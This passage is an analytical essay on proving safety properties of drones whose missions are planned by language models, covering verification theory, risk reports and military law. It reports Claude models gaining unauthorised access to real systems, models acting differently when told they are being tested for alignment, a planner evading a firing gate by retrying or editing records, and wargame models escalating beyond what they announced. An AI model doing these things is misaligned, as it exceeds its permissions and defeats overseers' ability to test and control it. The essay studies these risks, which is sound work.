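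$$\neg\langle\langle \text{planner} \rangle\rangle\, \Diamond\, \text{UnauthorisedRelease}$$

It means that the planning agent has no strategy guaranteed to lead to an unauthorised shot. That is weaker than it looks. A persuasive agent that could talk a tired officer into switching off the gate nine times out of ten would still satisfy the formula, because it might fail the tenth time. The more useful requirement puts the gate in charge:

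$$\langle\langle \text{gate} \rangle\rangle\, \Box\, \neg\text{UnauthorisedRelease}$$

The formula is now true only if the gate has a strategy that prevents every unauthorised shot, whatever the planner, the officers and the enemy do, so it is false if an officer can switch the gate off. Even if the formula is true, the engineers still have to prove that the gate's program follows such a strategy.

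A strategy may use only what the agent can observe. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road, and the enemy has mined one of them. The other road is safe, but a planner that can't tell which is which has no strategy that guarantees a safe arrival, because it has to make the same choice in situations that look the same to it. If a scout reported the mines an hour ago, a planner that remembers the report has such a strategy, while one that uses only the current camera image does not. Logicians call a partial view "imperfect information" and the ability to use the whole history "perfect recall".

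When agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, no algorithm can decide every question that ATL can express. Researchers had cited this result for years from unpublished work before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof turns a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, into a game for three players. Players 1 and 2 are a team, and each sees only part of the game. Player 3 decides how the game branches.

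After any given number of moves, the game could have gone in many different ways. Dima and Ţiplea arrange these possible histories in a row, so that they represent the cells of the machine's memory tape. A player has to act the same way in two histories that look the same to that player. Player 1 can't tell some neighbouring histories apart, and player 2 can't tell others apart, so between them they have to pass information correctly from cell to cell. The team can keep the game out of its single error state only by copying each step of the machine's computation. So, for a machine $M$:

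$$\langle\langle 1,2 \rangle\rangle\, \Box\, \text{ok} \quad\text{if and only if}\quad M \text{ never halts}$$

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every game of this kind, whether the team wins. Although the game has a finite number of states and its formula is shorter than the drone's firing rule, a strategy may depend on a history of any length, so there is no limit to how many strategies a tool might have to consider.

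Two drones with separate cameras and a common enemy resemble this game. But the result only rules out a method that works for every such game, and a tool may easily solve a particular one. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem becomes decidable in certain cases, such as games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. A lead drone that receives all of its wingman's data would fit, but two drones that have lost contact over different valleys would not. Limiting every player to a fixed amount of memory also helps, because a tool can then try every strategy, though this might take too long to be practical.

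For the agent at the headquarters, describing the situation to a verification tool is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The tool needs a list of the players, their possible moves and what each player can see, and nobody can write that list when a move can be any sentence.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a computer science result from the 1950s, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem is sometimes used to argue that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI system, but that claim is stronger than what the theorem proves.

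No tool can take any program and always report correctly whether it will ever fire outside the assigned area. Given a program P that has nothing to do with weapons, one can write a program Q that runs P and then, if P finishes, fires outside the area. Q breaks the rule if and only if P finishes, so such a tool could determine whether any program finishes, a problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

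None of this prevents a proof about one particular program. The model checker proved the drone's rule by visiting every reachable state. Engineers can also use a tool that reports either "proved" or "could not prove", and install only the programs it proves correct. The tool will reject some correct programs, which the engineers can then rewrite in a simpler form. They can't simplify a language model in a comparable way, because training produced its weights and nobody wrote them line by line.

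Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text, because the model has a finite number of possible inputs and someone could in principle try them all. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and an input of 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, so the obstacle is size, as it was with ten drones on a grid. The theorem becomes more relevant when the agent can write programs and run them on other computers, because its behavior may then depend on what an arbitrary program does.

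### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think advanced AI should come with guarantees anyway. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

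The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than could really happen, as the drone's model did. The specification should reflect a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally after public deliberation. The guarantee applies to the AI agent together with the hardware and software around it, so a proof about a release gate could be part of the guarantee.

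Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing is not enough. Testers spent months examining ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger, and a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a fair argument for theory, but it understates the difficulty of the task because wind and water, unlike an adversary, don't search for a bridge's weak points.

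Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) is one of the most detailed critiques. Its first objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to check for internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

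The next two objections concern the world model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson argues that most serious AI threats involve people, so modeling those threats precisely would require precise models of bodies and minds.

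Dickson also expects AI to help much more with proving than with modelling, at least until it is far beyond human level, by which point it would be too late. The last objection is that a proof about a machine does not show that a given physical machine matches the one in the proof. Its chips may have defects or hidden changes, so inspectors would have to keep examining the hardware. This problem applies fully to weapons, including any drone sold with a verified gate.

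One commenter on the essay replies that it addresses a much stronger claim than the advocates made, since they never proposed to simulate whole human bodies. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and chips that work only in a set area or for a limited time. The reply seems right about such devices. The geofence on the Little Bird helicopter shows that engineers can prove the software part of a similar claim, and that the software can then survive an attack. But these guarantees are narrow. A ban on listed pathogens is like the drone's list of protected sites, and no such list defines an acceptable strategy for a border dispute.

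Another idea is to replace the trained network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method wrote a Python program that did the same thing as the network, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. If this worked for a general-purpose agent, it would remove the problem of unreadable weights. People could then see the agent's strategy, but they would still argue about whether it was acceptable, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as a correct sum.

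Another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that developers who built only verified tools would fall behind those who built generally capable AI.

Much of the visible progress in 2025 and 2026, such as Claude's proofs about software libraries and better tools for neural networks, has been in the verifier. Dickson was right to expect AI to help with proofs, and it has helped on a very large scale without superintelligence. But none of these results depends on a model of how a rival government interprets troop movements, so they do little to answer the objections about world models.

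### Evidence about a model's aims without a proof

Developers of general-purpose models still have to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about the risk that a model acts on harmful aims nobody intended it to have, a form of misalignment. Its eight claims are supported by tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably couldn't undermine the company's checks without leaving evidence. Several of the other claims depend on this one, because a failure to find harmful aims is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

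Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has harmful aims, and that the tests would expose such aims nine times out of ten. If the tests find nothing, and they never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1\%$$

If the model can recognise most of the tests, so that they would expose harmful aims only two times in ten, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised the problem in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6.

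METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's August report was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

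An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. But the proof about the drone's gate holds no matter how capable the program sending the requests is, as long as that program can't bypass the gate or persuade someone to switch it off.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in who can check them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. A government would probably classify the code of a weapon's release gate, but it could give the code and the proof to an ally, which could check them with its own proof assistant instead of relying on the manufacturer's word.

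Developers also search records of what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

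A search on this scale is useful, but it can miss incidents that the first scan fails to flag or that Claude misjudges. Finding four incidents in 481 million transcripts also doesn't give the rate at which a model does this, because the first scan found no sign of internet access in about 98 per cent of the transcripts, so few of them could have contained such an incident. When Mythos 5 had a real internet connection in AISI's exercise, it went out of bounds in about one run in five.

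## What can still be proved when a language model plans the mission?

Engineers can prove that no request from the agent at the headquarters leads to a shot outside the five rules, though nobody can yet prove that the agent has a good strategy. They assume as little as possible about the agent, so the proof has to hold whether it misreads a map, follows instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document, or pursues a goal that a war would advance.

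### One proof for every planner

In the 3,072-state model, the drone fires whenever its records allow a shot. For the release rule, this is already the worst case. A planner that requests only some of those shots removes possible shots and adds none. The model also lets all five facts change freely, so it covers anything the planner brings about by moving the drone. If the drone senses, checks and fires in a single step, the result is

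$$\text{for every planner } P:\quad P + \text{gate} \ \models\ \Box\,(\text{Release} \to \text{all five conditions hold})$$

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The planner may have a trillion weights, but the proof needs only one yes-or-no value from it: whether it is requesting a shot.

Suppose the agent sends four requests in one night:

| Request | What is wrong with it | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
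| Fire at a truck | The agent mixed up two grid references, and the truck is outside the area | Blocks the shot |
| Fire at a rocket launcher beside a clinic | The agent relied on an old report that the clinic had closed | Blocks the shot, because the clinic is on the list of protected sites |
| Fire at an armoured vehicle "approved by the commander" | The commander has approved nothing | Blocks the shot, because there is no valid message |
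| Fire at another armoured vehicle, with valid authorisation | It is carrying envoys to ceasefire talks | Allows the shot |

The argument holds only if every path to the weapon passes through the gate and the planner can't alter the facts the gate reads. The second condition is harder to ensure with a general-purpose agent, because people give it broad access to make it useful. That access could let it delete the clinic from the shared map or use the commander's account to authorise its own requests.

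If the agent can't change any of the five records, the weapon can fire in only one of the 32 combinations of the five facts. Each record that the agent can change doubles that number, so if it can change all five, the weapon can fire in all 32. The gate therefore needs its own copies of the map and the lists, and it should accept an authorisation only if the commander has signed it with a key that the agent can't use.

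A planner can also affect what the gate sees without changing any record, because it decides where the drone flies and how often it asks to fire. Suppose the perception system mistakes a civilian lorry for a troop carrier in one of every 1,000 views. If the views are independent and the agent tries 500 of them, the chance that at least one request passes is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

An agent with orders to find troop carriers might do this without bad intentions, by moving the drone and trying again after each refusal. Real views of the same lorry are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide. The gate could record its refusals and accept only a few requests per object, and engineers could prove that it keeps to that limit.

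### What the gate leaves open

The proof doesn't cover where the agent sends the drones or which permitted targets it chooses. The agent could move all the drones north and leave a convoy in the south unprotected, and the gate would have nothing to check. If there are 50 permitted targets, the agent might keep proposing vehicles that belong to the one enemy general who favours a ceasefire.

Permitted strikes can also add up to a result that nobody would have approved. Suppose the enemy's army uses all four bridges into a town, so each is a permitted target, and few civilians are near any of them at night. The gate allows all four strikes, and the next morning no ambulance can reach the town's hospital.

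Nor does the proof show that the mission will succeed, since the gate might block every request.

Engineers can cover some of this by adding more gates. A geofence can limit where the drones fly, a counter can limit the number of strikes per day, and another rule can require at least one bridge to stay standing. These rules need only positions and counts, so engineers can prove that the system follows them much as they do for the release rule. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and the bridge rule will exist only if someone has noticed that the hospital depends on the bridges.

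### Checking a plan before the mission

Engineers can also check parts of a plan before the vehicle leaves. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a person's English order into a temporal-logic formula with places and time limits. A separate program, the feasibility filter, splits the formula into parts. For each part, it calculates the set of starting positions from which the vehicle can do what that part requires, despite disturbances within assumed limits.

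If the vehicle's real starting position is outside any of these sets, the filter rejects the order and the language model tells the person which part is impossible. Otherwise, a conventional planning program works out the route.

In one test, a simulated school bus had to make three pick-ups between 8:30 and 9:00. A school zone, closed until 9:00, made one of them unreachable. ChatGPT-4o labeled the mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 labeled it potentially feasible. The filter correctly rejected all three models' formulas.

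The filter proves that the vehicle can satisfy each part of the formula separately, if the model of its motion is accurate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the vehicle can satisfy them together. The patrol drone might be able to reach either a northern checkpoint or a southern one within ten minutes, but not both, and the route planner would have to detect that conflict.

There is also no proof that the formula matches the order. ChatGPT-4o's formula for the school bus leaves out the lower half of one obstacle, so a route planner that relied on the formula alone could send the bus through that half. Llama 4's formula requires the bus to make the pick-ups in a fixed sequence, which nobody had asked for.

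Splitting a formula can also make it stricter. One of the system's methods turns "stay out of this zone until you have reached the goal" into "never enter this zone" and "reach the goal". Applied to "do not fire until the commander authorises it", the same method would produce "never fire" and "get the authorisation". This is safe, but the drone could not attack anything, even with authorisation. Splitting also makes planning faster. In one test, it cut the time to plan a 30-second flight from 286 seconds to 41.

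A check before take-off is useful for catching impossible orders before anyone relies on them. It can't replace the gate, because it can't establish whether someone will surrender an hour later.

### When the planner also advises the commander

The drone's fourth rule requires valid human authorisation. The gate can check that the commander signed the message, but not whether the commander understood the situation. If the agent proposes the target, chooses the images and writes the summary, the commander may add little to the agent's assessment. In the case of the envoys, the summary might have left out an intercepted message about the talks, and the gate would still have been correct to accept the authorisation as valid.

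Experiments can partly measure how often people accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could switch to it.

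In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are about 8 and 18 per cent, adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing, which is a sensible response.

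Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which people's first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to switch.

The cadets did fairly well, but they made their own judgment before they saw the advice, and in these trials the picture contained everything they needed to check it. An officer at the agent's headquarters who reads only the agent's summary has neither advantage. The comparison with civilians is also imperfect, because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

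Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these mistakes when the automation is consistently accurate. A better planner could therefore make the commander less likely to catch its remaining errors. People also make the opposite mistake, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

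Armed forces already use language models in this role. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources to help identify targets, and it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool meant to be faster still. An Iran-linked adversary also used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

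Faster targeting leaves less time to check each target. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, partly because of AI. At that rate, one target every 86 seconds, ten officers sharing the approvals equally around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, though planners had probably prepared many of the targets earlier. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

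A headquarters could copy the more favourable conditions of the West Point experiment. Officers could see images that the agent did not select, and record their own judgment before reading its recommendation. Staff could also insert deliberately bad proposals, with no weapon connected, to measure how many the officers catch. The gate could reject any authorisation that arrives less than two minutes after the officer opened the file. Engineers can prove that the gate enforces this delay, but they cannot prove that the officer uses the time to think about the decision.

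### How language models behave in wargames

Nobody can prove what a language model will propose, so researchers test models in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each game, one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. Each model played ten games from each of three starting scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

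The researchers scored de-escalation at −2, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violence at 28 and nuclear strikes at 60. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant decline in its score over the game. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. About 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, were nuclear, and the reason it gave for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack.

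These models are long out of date. The scale is also debatable, since 15 acts of posturing score the same as one nuclear strike, though Rivera and colleagues tried two other scales.

In a partial repeat, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter found that simple changes greatly reduced escalation. They ran the neutral scenario ten times for each change, using one small model, Mistral-7B. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

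That conclusion seems too strong for ten games. If none of ten independent games includes a nuclear strike, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the less aggressive model may have been worse at planning.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on the escalation scale.

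At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2's median peak was higher in games with a deadline (900) than in games without one (175). Only some scenarios had deadlines, however, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap.

The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of them and objects that the totals for each model include their effects. This is a fair criticism of the totals. As Payne states, both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents that replaced a less extreme choice. In a real weapon, a proved gate could prevent the technical version of this failure by carrying out only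 the action requested.

A gate that blocked every nuclear option would have prevented nuclear use in these games, but it would not have made the models offer concessions or act as they had announced. At the middle levels of escalation, Claude went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They also think the models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. The first point is a good reason not to use these games to predict human decisions, but it matters less here because the headquarters needs to know what a language model would do.

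It matters more when the planner has to predict how people will react. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models in an Arctic wargame tended to make states behave too rationally and could underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. A planner with this weakness might send armed drones to the border because it predicts that the neighbour will stay calm and not react.

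A more general objection is that the games are artificial. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a game against a country that could not retaliate. The prompt included an instruction to win, didn't mention civilians, and guaranteed victory if they launched. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language, which may mainly show that it followed the instructions.

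The differences between languages are harder to dismiss. The experiment covered three scenarios in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up with the same English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

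A single sentence can have a similar effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war in 32 scenarios that varied factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model judged every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for 12,800 answers in total. Adding the sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 when it was added.

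All 20 models failed the experiment, which is close to the comparison between watched and unwatched runs, although the task was very simple and the sentence was an unusually obvious clue. The gate's proof is unaffected, because the prompt is not an input to the gate. For everything else the planner does, testers need to use the language, deadlines and instructions of the real headquarters, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

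## What evidence do military policy and the law of war ask for?

Before US forces can use a weapon like the patrol drone, senior officials must decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main rules for that decision.

### What the US directive requires

The directive calls for "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. These, together with training and doctrine, must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures. The weapon must also complete attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from its operator.

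The directive never mentions formal proof, so a manufacturer could submit one as evidence but could also win approval without one. The 2012 version had stricter wording. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that it required the measures to "ensure" these results. The new wording seems more realistic, because no set of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave in war, and a proof can do so only under its assumptions. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It leaves a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

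The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. So a drone that never fires would satisfy the five rules but not the directive. Unintended attacks include those that cause more collateral damage than the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. The directive lists coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations among the possible causes. A proof about the release gate thoroughly covers coding errors in the gate but hardly addresses the other causes.

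The directive comes closest to formal methods in its rules on changing a weapon already in use. It describes a weapon by its "operating states" and a matrix of the possible moves between them, which is also how a model checker represents a program. Testers must identify any new states after a software change, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole weapon again. Suppose engineers add a yes-or-no record of jamming to the drone's 3,072-state model, doubling it to 6,144 states. A model checker could list every new state the drone can reach and every one in which it fires, and the testers could start with those. The directive calls for the "best-available" methods here, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that model checking is one of them.

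The directive's best-known requirement is much harder to turn into a specification. A weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, which does not mean that a person must approve each target. Engineers can prove something narrower, such as that an operator's order to stop always blocks the next shot, but somebody else has to decide whether that provides an appropriate level of judgment.

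Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before forces use them. The exceptions are broad:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patrol drone | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not a purely defensive weapon |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | No, if an operator can stop it | Exception for defence against objects |
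| A drone that attacks only the vehicles its operator picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A landmine | No | The directive excludes mines |
| An agent that recommends targets to a headquarters | Probably not | It is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, or not a weapon system at all |

The last row shows a significant gap, since an agent that chooses what a commander sees can affect more attacks than a single drone can. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

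### What Congress proposed in 2026

The 2023 directive was still in force in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write much of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would keep the directive's review process and add criteria for verification and testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record its "target selection data and logic" and comply with international law and the ROE. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

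A legal duty to comply with ROE could apply to outcomes or to design. If it applies to outcomes, the drone violates it by firing at the muddy ambulance, even though its gate worked perfectly. If it applies to design, the manufacturer has to show that the drone enforces the rules as well as its information allows, and a proof about the gate would be some of the strongest evidence available. The design reading is probably easier to enforce before a weapon enters service, but the outcome reading gives manufacturers more reason to improve the cameras.

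A release gate is well suited to the duty to keep records. For each request, it can log five values along with the time and its decision, so anyone who knows the rules can check the result. A neural network can log the image and its confidence score, but it may have no readable "logic" to record.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares separate bills introduced by several senators. Most require testing but include little detail about what a successful test should show. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill has one of the clearer standards. It requires an AI system that uses force to make no more errors than trained human operators. The Maven targeting system would have failed this standard in early tests, where it identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

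Even this standard depends on which errors count. Suppose an operator looks at 1,000 vehicles, misses five tanks and mistakes five civilian lorries for tanks. A drone shown the same vehicles misses no tanks but mistakes nine lorries for them. The drone makes nine errors to the operator's ten, but it would attack almost twice as many lorries. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would at least reveal such mistakes, because it requires tests with a realistic civilian presence.

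The Senate committee gave the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking these weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027. Proofs might help a shrinking office a little, because rechecking them by computer takes little work. The office would still need people to test in the field whether, for example, a drone can recognise a tank in snow.

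By early December, the House and Senate had failed to agree on a compromise and had introduced competing bills (Cole, *Competing defense bills emerge*, Newsweek, 2026). The House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and an alternative route through testing for some programmes. These subjects are narrower than the Senate committee's framework, whose future remained open.

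In June, the House Armed Services Committee had also approved an amendment relevant to the agent at the headquarters. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, the amendment would require new Pentagon policy for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, including target development. That would begin to close the gap in the directive.

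### Legal reviews and changing software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before forces use the weapon. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn what evidence the lawyers saw.

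A single review works fairly well for a bullet, whose effects stay the same for decades. The patrol drone's effects depend on software that may change every month. Suppose lawyers approve the drone partly because it rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and each of the next ten updates raises that error rate by a tenth. No single update looks important, but the final rate is about 2.6 times the rate they approved.

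The directive sensibly guards against this by requiring new senior approval when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. Scharre calls the addition of this requirement particularly consequential. Each update is compared with the version that officials approved rather than the most recent one. But the people who judge whether a change is substantial may be the same people who want to use the update. A proof makes part of that judgment easier. If the gate is isolated from the decision program, its proof still holds after the program is updated, so reviewers can spend their time on what did change.

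Commanders write rules of engagement for a particular mission, often years after the legal review, so the reviewing lawyers can't check compliance with them. But if the gate's proof covers every value its limits can take, a legal officer needs to check only the values for the new mission.

This works until the ROE contain a new kind of condition. If a commander orders the drone not to fire at any vehicle that is towing a trailer, the gate has no existing value for that condition. Engineers have to add a predicate, build and test a trailer detector, and repeat part of the proof. The change could also require a new legal review, even though the order only adds a restriction. A commander who needs the restriction quickly might do better to ban attacks in the places where people use trailers.

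### Can a commander verify a target in advance?

Article 57 of the same protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Suppose a commander activates the patrol drone at 20:00, and at 23:40 it fires at an armoured vehicle. At 20:00 that vehicle was in a shed 50 kilometres away, and the commander did not know it existed.

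The international lawyer Aurel Sari argued in 2026 that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify a target at the moment they activate an autonomous weapon. The example of the vehicle in the shed supports this, because the commander can verify at 20:00 that armoured vehicles in the area usually belong to the enemy, but cannot verify that this one does or that its crew will not have surrendered by 23:40.

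How the duty to verify applies depends on what counts as the attack. If each shot is a separate attack, verification has to continue until the drone fires. If the whole night's operation is one attack, the commander could argue that the limits on area, time and target type were the feasible verification, and that the drone's sensors carried it out. The second view makes autonomous weapons far easier to use lawfully, but it uses "verify" loosely, because a commander who has checked a category of vehicles has only made a prediction about the individual ones.

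The US Law of War Manual holds that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons. On this view, the drone does not have to make legal determinations, but its users must employ it with enough care, given how reliable it is. That answers the objection that a machine cannot obey the law, but it doesn't quite answer Sari, because it leaves open how long the users' duty lasts. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states limit the problem through new rules that ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of the others.

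The word "feasible" also creates a problem when a drone loses its data link. While the link works, an officer could look at each target before the drone fires, so the law may well require this. If the enemy jams the link, the check is no longer feasible. An army could then claim a weaker duty to verify whenever its radio failed. A commander can avoid this by ordering the drone to hold fire without a link, but jamming then becomes an effective defence.

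If verification has to continue until the shot, engineers can make part of it a formal requirement:

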